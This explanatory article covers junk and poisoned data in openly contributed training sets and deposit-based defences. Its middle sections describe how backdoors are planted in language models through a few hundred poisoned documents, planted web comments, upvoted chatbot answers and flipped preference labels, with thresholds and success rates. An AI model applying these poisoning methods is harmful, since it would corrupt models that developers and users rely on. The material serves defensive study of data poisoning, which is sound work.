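# Deposits, Duplicate Rejection and Model Checks Against Bad Data in Openly Contributed Training Sets

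## How does bad data get into training sets that anyone can add to?

Open contribution means letting anyone, without vetting, submit examples to a training set, the material from which a machine-learning system learns. It can gather more data, in more languages, than most organisations could afford to write themselves. It also lets in two kinds of bad data. Junk data consists of careless, random or copied submissions from people who are not trying to change the system's behaviour. Poisoned data is chosen to damage or steer the system, and submitting it is called data poisoning. Designers of open collections have proposed three defences relevant to both kinds: taking a deposit from contributors, rejecting submissions that closely resemble earlier ones, and using a trained model or a test set to check new data.

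### Examples, labels and models

A training example is a single item that a system learns from, such as an email or a restaurant review. It usually comes with an answer attached, called a label, such as "spam" for the email or four stars for the review. Training produces a model, which is a set of numbers used to predict the answer for a new input.

Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, trained a simple model called a perceptron to judge film reviews by which of 100 common words they contained. The model stores one number, called a weight, for each word. It adds up the weights of the words it finds in a review and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. Training changes the weights only when the model's answer disagrees with the label.

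Suppose a model gives the word "boring" a weight of −2 and "bad" a weight of −1. A review containing both words scores −3, so the model classifies it as unfavourable. Someone then submits that review with the label "favourable". Because the label disagrees with the model's answer, the training rule raises each weight by one, to −1 and 0, and the review scores −1. A second copy of the submission raises the weights to 0 and 1, so the review scores +1 and the model classifies it as favourable. If the sender did this on purpose, it is label flipping, which means poisoning by attaching the wrong label to a real example. An accidental mislabel would change the weights in the same way. In a real training set, many honest examples pull the weights back, so this example doesn't show how much a few bad ones would change the model.

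Poisoned data can also have a narrower effect by teaching a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in the user's message.

When a chatbot learns from conversations, the written reply serves as the label, since the model learns to imitate it. In other projects, people rank two or more replies to the same message, and the ranking serves as the label.

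### Three routes into a training set

The simplest route is direct submission, where people write examples on request. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers wrote about 153,000 chat messages and did most of the checking. Several volunteers reviewed each opening prompt before the conversation could continue, and the site automatically removed a message once multiple users marked it as spam. Moderators reviewed anything that users marked as hate speech, sexual content or personal information. Contributors earned points for their work and lost points when others voted their messages down. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints against them, and could delete everything a user had written.

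These checks had removed 3,422 of 74,781 sampled messages, about 4.6%. An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages higher scores than the rest, but their average scores were still low, so the detector could not have replaced the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some deleted messages were merely inaccurate or badly written, and concede that some users may have automated their text entry.

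Donated chat logs come from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes and agree to share the transcript. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT on those terms, with no account needed, and published about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. They removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, but kept abusive material so that researchers could study it. At least one of two detectors flagged 10.46% of user turns as abusive. They describe no step for judging whether a conversation was worth learning from.

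ShareGPT did even less to screen contributions. ChatGPT users posted conversations on the website to show other people, and researchers later collected the posts. The people who downloaded the conversations had to do any cleaning themselves. The copy that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison held 94,145 conversations.

The logs were still useful. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model on raw WildChat conversations, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a standard test of chatbot answers, against 6.13 for Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ShareGPT. But an unguarded log can also collect many near-duplicates, submissions that differ only slightly from one already in the set. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined WildChat-4.8M, a later, larger version of the collection. They counted a conversation as "templated" if at least 100 conversations opened with exactly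 the same 500 characters, and found that 39% of the collection was templated. The most common template, instructions for a playful persona in a gaming group's chat, occurred about 200,000 times. Others were for translating recipes or sorting job advertisements, and nearly all of the top ten arrived in bursts after September 2024. It looks as if people had connected their own software to a free chatbot and had no reason to think about the training set.

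The remaining route is paid crowd work, in which a company or researcher posts small tasks online and pays strangers to do them. It is not fully open, because workers need an account, but they may be vetted only lightly. The particular problem with this route is that the pay can motivate people to submit bad data.

### Who sends bad data, and why

People submit bad data because they are careless, want to be paid for volume, want the model to fail or misbehave, or are honestly mistaken. The same person can do so for different reasons at different times. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor who had rated model outputs for several AI companies. The contractor sometimes paid no attention and chose at random, and at other times deliberately picked the worst output as sabotage. The company paid for both kinds of rating and could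 not have told from a single bad one whether it was careless or deliberate.

Payment per item rewards volume because the payer sees the answer but not the effort behind it. Suppose a task pays $1.25 and takes five minutes to do carefully, which works out to $15 an hour. Someone who clicks through it in one minute earns $75 an hour if the payer accepts everything, and $37.50 if the payer rejects half of the junk. If there is no ban or fine, the payer has to reject more than four in five junk answers before careful work pays better. Harris and Waggoner complained that spammers on ordinary crowd platforms can submit nonsense and still get paid, which is one reason their scheme requires a deposit.

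Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, seems to have received a lot of bad data from its contributors. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 investigation by the magazine *Inc.* into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors sending gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Former contractors told the magazine that many of these people still got paid, and that some of those the company caught came back through a VPN, which disguises a user's internet address. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

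Some people will work to poison training data without being paid, as a project called Poison Fountain shows. In January 2026 it began supplying website owners with links to computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. Owners could hide the links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages for training) to pick up. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's statement of purpose: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Nobody pays the site owners who take part. Their pages are not submissions to an open collection, however, since the crawlers come uninvited.

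A Reddit group with the same interest, also founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). After a coordinated round of posts, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo for a while included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The episode does not establish that any model had learned the claim in training, because a search summary can draw on pages found when the user asks the question. Reddit called the group clearly satire and took no action against it. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that brands do something functionally similar when they try to shape what AI systems say about them.

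Some bad labels come from honest error, which probably no rule can remove. Harris and Waggoner allow for data that is neither good nor bad but ambiguous. Hicke and Tomlinson encountered such data when they labelled 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed. Although they had designed the task, they agreed on only 62% of the labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as one in which a user typed "Hi" and got a polite reply. If one of them had been an outside contributor and the other had checked the work, over a third of the labels would have looked wrong.

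### What language models changed

Workers who wanted to skip a writing task used to have to submit something short, copied or meaningless, which a reviewer could spot. Now they can paste in a fluent, relevant paragraph from a chatbot. Cox found that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were losing their jobs for doing this. An internal document told the reviewers who police these contractors not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead.

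Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how common the practice is. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people in the United States to answer surveys about drones and privacy, and recorded every keystroke, copy and paste. They flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions, or who admitted to using AI. On the five-minute version, they flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small tasks. All the participants had approval rates above 98% for past work, so a high approval rate did not rule out the practice.

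Those groups are small, and Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used a chatbot. Their count also includes people who only wanted help with grammar. Still, the gap between the platforms is much too wide to be due to chance. Of the flagged participants, 67.4% correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question, against 90.9% of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried could answer it. Xu and Malkin guess that the flagged participants pasted in the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. When the researchers disabled pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 29.4% sent the older kind of low-quality answer instead, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

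Other estimates vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidently AI-written answers in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 on Mechanical Turk. The low figure need not contradict the high ones, because Prolific's researchers were looking for software that fills in a survey by itself, while Xu and Malkin counted people who paste. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector.

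When the researchers in the Prolific study ran real chatbots through the survey, the chatbots beat humans on nearly every measure of quality, so a check based only on quality would accept them all. If anything reveals machine-written answers, it is their similarity to one another. Xu and Malkin compared the meaning of answers on a scale where 1 is identical, and the flagged answers averaged 0.535 with each other, against 0.347 for the rest. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated responses, and about a third of those 44 cited high similarity across workers as a sign.

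Similar answers from different accounts may also come from one person. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to escape a limit or penalty. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants shared closely related internet addresses, while none of their Prolific participants did. This may indicate coordination but does not prove it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market in European accounts on AI-training platforms, where pay depends on the worker's country.

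### Terms for the defences

A deposit is money that a contributor puts down with a submission. The contributor gets it back if the collection accepts the data and loses it if the data fails the check. Blockchain projects call this loss slashing. A deposit changes the clicker's calculation above because submitting junk that fails the check now costs money. It is less of a deterrent to a saboteur who is willing to pay, and a contributor who makes an honest mistake can lose as much as one who cheats.

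Harris and Waggoner put the deposits in a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. The contract cannot make anyone pay a fine afterwards, so contributors deposit the money first.

A contribution network still needs a validator, a person or machine that checks submissions and decides which are bad. In OpenAssistant, volunteers read the submissions. A reference model, an already trained model used to judge new submissions, compares its own answer with the contributor's label. A held-out test set contains correctly labelled examples that are kept out of training and used to measure the model, so a drop in the score can reveal harmful additions. Someone has to write those correct labels, and people would disagree about them for material like Hicke and Tomlinson's 300 conversations.

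## How much damage can a few bad contributions do?

The damage depends mostly on whether the bad items push the model in the same direction. People who click at random make mistakes that largely cancel out, so it takes a lot of junk to spoil a model. Someone who plans the mistakes can make them all push the same way, and a few hundred such items may be enough, even among millions of honest ones.

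### Random mistakes and planned ones

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried both on the same data. They took 8,000 images of handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST, altered 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and trained several simple models on the result. They then measured each model's accuracy on 2,000 untouched images. To imitate random mistakes, they gave each chosen image a wrong label picked by chance. To create a backdoor, they added a small white square to each chosen image and labelled it "0", whatever digit it showed. These are their results for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs much as the perceptron does:

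| Share of images altered | Accuracy after random labels | Accuracy after backdoor | Marked digits misread as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 90.1% | – |
| 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Accuracy fell as the share of random labels rose. The backdoor barely affected accuracy, so anyone who checked only accuracy on a held-out test set would accept a model that misreads nearly every marked digit. Random labels lowered a random forest model's accuracy by less than one point at any of these shares, but it still learned the backdoor perfectly.

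Random mistakes do so little damage because they are spread over many wrong answers. If 20% of the threes get a random wrong label, 80% are still labelled "3", while each of the nine wrong digits gets only about 2.2%. The right answer outnumbers any particular wrong one by 36 to 1. A task with only two labels has a smaller margin, since flipping 20% leaves a ratio of 4 to 1 and flipping 40% leaves 3 to 2. Damage can then rise faster than the share of wrong labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), the accuracy of a small language model that classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable fell from 94.4% to 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 57.7% with 40%.

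Contributors can also make the same mistake without coordinating. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing the same share to whichever option the model most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the direction makes sense. Honest contributors who share a misunderstanding could do more harm than the same number of people clicking at random.

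### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 420,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, were enough to poison their largest model, which was trained on 260 billion. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of this model's data would have to supply 260 million tokens.

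The researchers studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The attacker in this experiment controls only the contents of those documents.

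One hundred documents were too few to install the backdoor, but 250 installed it in models of every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter, later stage of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here the backdoor made a chatbot comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

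The likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them doesn't teach a model that the trigger should have no effect. In contrast, every correctly labelled three is evidence against a mislabelled three.

A backdoor can take fewer or more than 250 poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model start agreeing to harmful requests, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A more complicated behaviour needed many more. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a model that operates software to add a hidden action to the one its user had asked for. They trained it 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 was 49% of the data. Near the threshold,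 four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% on triggered requests.

The damage also depends on the model, in ways no one can yet predict. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models of different sizes. One that made models misclassify text worked almost every time on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests.

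### Does later training remove it?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model into an assistant, usually on more carefully selected data, and this might undo the poisoning. Souly and colleagues saw a related backdoor fade slowly when they continued training on clean text, but they did not test a realistic version of the later training stages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived every later stage of training. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

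That result is worrying, but it took roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, using a second type of trigger that had worked less well. The agent then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger with the full number of documents, and the low figure comes from one run. A few hundred documents can make a raw model produce gibberish, but there is much less evidence that so few could plant a harmful action that lasts. It is hard to say whether that would hold for much larger models, since the effect grew with model size in these experiments.

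### Poison in web comments

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training text, but an outsider would have to find a way to get them there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an outsider could do this using only comments left on other people's web pages.

The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with their own text in the saved copies, not on the live sites, and ran the copies through the software that one open project uses to prepare its data. The step that extracts plain text from each page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three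 figures gives about 0.13%, or one success for every 750 pages tried.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. Most of the pages tried would have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that.

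However, the target of 250 in this calculation comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words. When Graf and colleagues trained models on such text, the smallest dose they tried was 0.001% of tokens. For their largest model, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At one comment per page, an attacker would have to try several million pages to get that many in. A smaller dose might also have worked, but they did not test one.

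The poisoned text in these experiments praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Graf and colleagues checked how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% with the smallest dose and 71.5% with a dose 100 times as large.

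Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. The same model then favoured the promoted company 53.6% of the time after the small dose and 54.0% after the large one, against 51.3% without poison. At the largest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models retaining more of the poison's effect. Perhaps a mild preference is easier to overwrite than a fixed response to a trigger, but neither experiment tests that.

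An open collection lacks most of the obstacles that protect a web-scale one. Contributors submit items directly, without having to find a page with a comment section or hope that a crawler visits it, so only the collection's own checks determine how many get in.

### Poisoned votes

Some developers train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users give to a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that these votes can teach a model false things, even though users don't write the answers. The attacker, who controlled only the prompts and the votes, used prompts that led the model to give a false answer some of the time and upvoted that answer when it appeared.

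One test used an imaginary animal called a "wag". Of the 2,000 votes in the training set, 200 were poisoned. Before training, the model picked the false description of a wag in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. Its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

Hillel and colleagues then varied the number of votes in a test with false financial news. The model already chose the false headline 34% of the time without any poisoned votes, and 100 poisoned votes were enough to cause a statistically significant rise. With 10,000 ordinary votes mixed in, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and so don't counteract them. This is much the same explanation as for the documents.

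Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions, neither the wag nor the false news appeared in the answers, even when 40% of 5,000 votes were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 votes, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, since 200 poisoned votes led the model to write it in 60% of open tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habit than to teach it a new fact. They worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots may have safeguards that they could not test.

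An attacker who can choose which labels to corrupt may need to change very few. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model, which learns from people's rankings to score a chatbot's replies and is used to train the chatbot. They ranked about 102,000 pairs of replies by how strongly each pair taught safe behaviour, then swapped the "better" and "worse" labels on a small number of the top-ranked pairs. The model's safety score fell sharply, while its score for ordinary chat barely changed. But they could see the whole dataset and change any label in it, which an outside contributor normally can't do.

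### When honest data makes poison stronger

Adding honest data can make poisoned data more harmful, whereas in the experiments described above it at worst failed to dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the poison did almost nothing until they added honest data.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The replies contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these exchanges. The copy never answered in German, whoever was asking. Next they added 100,000 similar exchanges, written without the German instruction and for users with other names or none. The copy then answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

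Lists of numbers can carry a preference for German because, as earlier research had found, a model can pass on traits to a copy of itself through patterns in unrelated text. The effect of adding honest data does not depend on this kind of transfer. Clarke and colleagues reproduced it with mislabelled images, using a small digit classifier and 500 poisoned digits that carried a white patch and the label "7". The classifier misread 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5%.

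Their explanation is that poison on its own is ambiguous. Every poisoned exchange contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model can't learn from these exchanges alone whether German goes with the task or the trigger. It tends to link German to the task, which makes up far more of the text, so ordinary questions about other things show no effect. Honest lists without the name rule out the task and leave only the trigger.

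They express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, L, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the full effect:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely similar clean examples reduces the last term to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, the middle term is 15, so L cannot exceed about 0.06 however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples.

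The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names or replaced the clean lists with general instructions. They used small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and mostly trained a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of the smaller model instead, the German answers usually disappeared again as training continued.

Still, an open collection could easily meet the conditions, because honest contributors supply large numbers of similar examples without the trigger. A reviewer might train a test model on one contributor's batch alone and find nothing wrong, but the same batch could create a backdoor once it was combined with everyone else's.

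### Share or number?

The harm from junk depends on its share of the data, and an imperfect check helps a great deal. If 20% of submissions are junk and a check rejects 90% of those while accepting all the good ones, junk makes up about 2.4% of what remains. In Khan and Abusaqer's test, even 5% of random labels lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Adding honest data reduces the share of junk further.

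To guard against deliberate poisoning, designers should count the bad items that get through. If a backdoor needs 250 items and the check rejects 90% of them, the attacker has to send 2,500. If the check rejects 99%, the attacker has to send 25,000. Adding honest data doesn't raise either number, and it may even make poisoning easier, because a few hundred extra submissions are less conspicuous in a larger collection. A collection of a million items that is 99.9% clean still contains 1,000 bad items, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

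A defence against poison therefore has to limit how many items one person can get accepted, including through multiple accounts (a Sybil attack), or make each attempt expensive. It can't rely on overall accuracy to reveal a backdoor, or on testing each batch separately. A cap on items doesn't guarantee safety either, because the thresholds in these experiments ranged from about 50 items to more than 750, depending on the behaviour and the model.

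## How does a refundable deposit discourage bad data?

A refundable deposit can make bad data cost more to submit than good data. An ordinary fee can't, because everyone pays it. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) found a similar problem in a plan to make every sender's computer solve a slow puzzle for each email. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each computer to about 250 messages a day, only four times the average number of legitimate messages a computer sent. Records from a large British internet provider showed that this would also stop many legitimate senders, because they sent far more than the average.

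*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a refundable bond instead. A stranger puts up money to send a message, and the recipient keeps the money if the message was a waste of time. The sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. With a $1 bond, someone who loses it 2% of the time pays an average of 2 cents a message, while someone who loses it 90% of the time pays 90 cents. Senders know what is in a message before the recipient reads it, so a bond encourages them to hold back messages that would waste the recipient's time. The same is true of training data, since people who click at random know that they did.

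### The rules of Deposit, Refund, and Take

Harris and Waggoner apply the idea to training data in a scheme they call "Deposit, Refund, and Take". A trained model, rather than a recipient, decides who gets their money back. In their notation, h is the model, x is an example, y is the label the contributor attaches to it, and h(x) is the model's own answer for x. The scheme has four steps:

1. **Deploy.** Someone puts a model h into a smart contract. The model must already give mostly correct answers.
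2. **Deposit.** A contributor submits x and y with a deposit, d. The contract stores the item and trains the model on it straight away.
3. **Refund.** After a waiting time, t, the contributor can ask for the money back. The contract runs the current model on x and returns the whole deposit if h(x) = y. It also adds one to the contributor's count of refunded items.
4. **Take.** If h(x) does not equal y, other contributors can claim shares of the deposit, provided they have had at least one item refunded themselves.

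If someone labels a hostile film review "favourable", other people are supposed to notice during the waiting time and submit the same review labelled "unfavourable", much as Wikipedia readers correct a bad edit. Their corrections push the model back towards the right answer, and the original contributor loses the deposit. If the model at first disagrees with a correct label, its contributor can still get a refund, because other submissions may have corrected the model before the waiting time ends. One worry is that the model used to judge the submissions is also trained on them.

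The contract trains on an item before anyone knows whether it will pass, and taking the deposit later does not undo the training. The deposit therefore penalizes contributors for bad data but does not keep that data out of the live model.

### Setting the deposit and the wait

Harris and Waggoner make the deposit depend on how recently anyone updated the model:

d ∝ 1 / (time since last update)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so halving the time since the last update doubles the deposit. If the deposit is $5.50 one hour after an update, it is $11 after half an hour, $330 after one minute and 23 cents after a day. The deposit is meant to discourage spam and to fund rewards for people who contributed correct data. It is also meant to stop the model from changing too often, which could make a home assistant, for example, react differently to the same spoken request several times a day.

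The formula does not depend on who made the last update, so someone with fifty accounts faces the same deposit as someone with one. This is a strength, but it also means that a burst of submissions from one person raises the deposit for everybody.

For the waiting time, Harris and Waggoner suggest at least a week, so that other people have time to submit corrections. The right length depends on how quickly the model learns. A model that changes a lot after each item might agree with a bad label almost immediately, and the sender could collect a refund before anyone corrected it. A model that changes slowly needs a long wait for a different reason, since it takes many examples to teach it something new. They also suggest that the wait could vary with the model's confidence:

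t ∝ 1 / P(h(x) = y)

Here P(h(x) = y) is the probability the model assigns to the contributor's label. If the wait is seven days for a label with a probability of 1, it is ten days at 0.7 and 70 days at 0.1. The reasoning is that a confident answer is unlikely to change later, so there is less need to wait. But contributors then get their deposits back soonest for data the model already handles well, and wait longest for data that could improve it the most.

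Even with a fixed wait, the safest way to get a refund is to submit data the model already gets right. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that this could bias the model towards what it already "knows". They respond that contributors still pay a transaction fee for each item, and that the contract could reject data too similar to what it already holds.

### Who gets the forfeited money

A contributor who reports a bad item receives a share of its deposit:

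share = d × (reporter's refunded items) / (everyone's refunded items)

The original paper says only that the share is proportional to this amount. *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) uses that proportion as an exact rule. A contributor with 200 of a collection's 1,000 refunded items can then claim $1.10 of a $5.50 deposit. The account that submitted the bad item cannot report it, and nobody can claim more than remains of the deposit.

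Claiming a share also costs a transaction fee, which was about 15 cents in September 2020 for the cheapest model Harris tested. Claiming part of a $5.50 deposit is therefore worthwhile only for someone with about 3% or more of all the refunded items. If 100 people have ten refunded items each, each person is entitled to 5.5 cents and would lose money by claiming it. Harris and Waggoner say that the reward should be large enough to cover the fee, but a large collection with many small contributors would need very large deposits to meet that condition. In practice, a few heavy contributors would have to police the data.

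Some money will go unclaimed because shares are too small or people forget to collect their refunds. The shares may also fail to add up to the full deposit, since the counts of refunded items change while people are claiming. Harris and Waggoner therefore add two later deadlines. After a time t_c, which is longer than t, the creator of the contract can take whatever is left of a deposit. After t_a, which is at least as long as t_c, anyone can take it. In his 2020 simulations, Harris set a one-day wait for refunds and reports, and let either of the two simulated participants take the remainder after nine days.

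The creator's deadline gives people a reason to set up models, but it also creates a conflict of interest. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the software developer Bram Cohen wants people to put down about $100 when they report a security flaw for a reward, but he warns that scammers could invent projects just to keep the deposits. A dishonest creator could likewise deploy a bad model and collect money from people whose labels were right. Harris and Waggoner's contracts offer some protection, because the model is public and anyone can try it for free before risking a deposit.

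The scheme doesn't pay for good data. An honest contributor gets the deposit back and profits only by taking money from people who submitted bad data. Honest contributors can therefore earn less as the deposits deter more bad data, and they earn nothing if nobody submits any. Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain* answers this objection in its FAQ with "That's great!" The scheme relies on people contributing because they want to improve models they use, which may be enough for some projects.

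### When is a deposit large enough?

Harris and Waggoner don't work out how large a deposit has to be in dollars. The calculation below uses invented values and is not from their paper.

Suppose that bad data passes the check with probability p and that each item that passes is worth g to the sender. The sender pays a fee, c, whether or not the item passes. On average, the sender gains pg, loses (1 − p)d in forfeited deposits and pays c. Sending bad data is unprofitable when

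d > (pg − c) / (1 − p)

An honest contributor faces a similar calculation. Suppose that good data is worth v to the contributor if it passes, and that it wrongly fails with probability q. Contributing is worthwhile only when

d < ((1 − q)v − c) / q

The first formula gives the minimum deposit and the second gives the maximum. Let g be $2, v be $0.50 and c be $0.20, which is close to the $0.19 to $0.26 that Harris and Waggoner reported for adding one item in May 2019. The maximum deposit is then $5.50 if 5% of honest data fails, and $1.00 if 20% fails.

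| Bad data that passes | Deposit must exceed | Workable if 5% of honest data fails? | Workable if 20% fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | $0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | $1.60 | Yes | No |
| 70% | $4.00 | Yes | No |
| 90% | $16.00 | No | No |

The smallest deposit that deters bad data rises steeply as more bad data passes the check, because a sender who is rarely caught has to lose a lot each time. If 5% of honest data fails the check, no deposit works once more than 76% of bad data passes. If 20% of honest data fails, that limit drops to 40%. A bigger deposit can't make up for a weak check, because honest people leave before it is big enough to deter those who send bad data.

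Deposits work even less well for data that people disagree about. The two WildChat researchers disagreed on 38% of labels. If a check failed honest labels at that rate, the deposit ceiling would be 29 cents, below the floor for a check that stops 70% of bad data. Harris and Waggoner advise contributors to submit only unambiguous data, which protects their deposits but leaves the collection without hard cases.

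The result also depends on how much honest people value contributing, v. If v is $0.25 instead of $0.50, the ceiling falls from $5.50 to $0.75. If v is below about $0.21, the fee alone deters them.

Another difficulty is that p varies with the kind of cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for networks of AI agents that put down deposits before doing tasks, estimates the chance of catching each kind separately. For manipulating the timing of work, the estimates range from about zero to more than 0.9, depending on how thorough the checking is. *AgentCity* then averages over the kinds of attack a task is likely to face.

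An average pass rate could be badly misleading for training data, because attackers can choose what to send. Suppose half of all bad items are of a kind that passes 30% of the time and half are of a kind that passes 90% of the time. The average is 60%, which gives a deposit floor of $2.50, below the $5.50 ceiling. But at that deposit, someone who sends only the second kind makes $1.35 per item. The designer has to set the deposit for the kind of bad data that the check catches least often.

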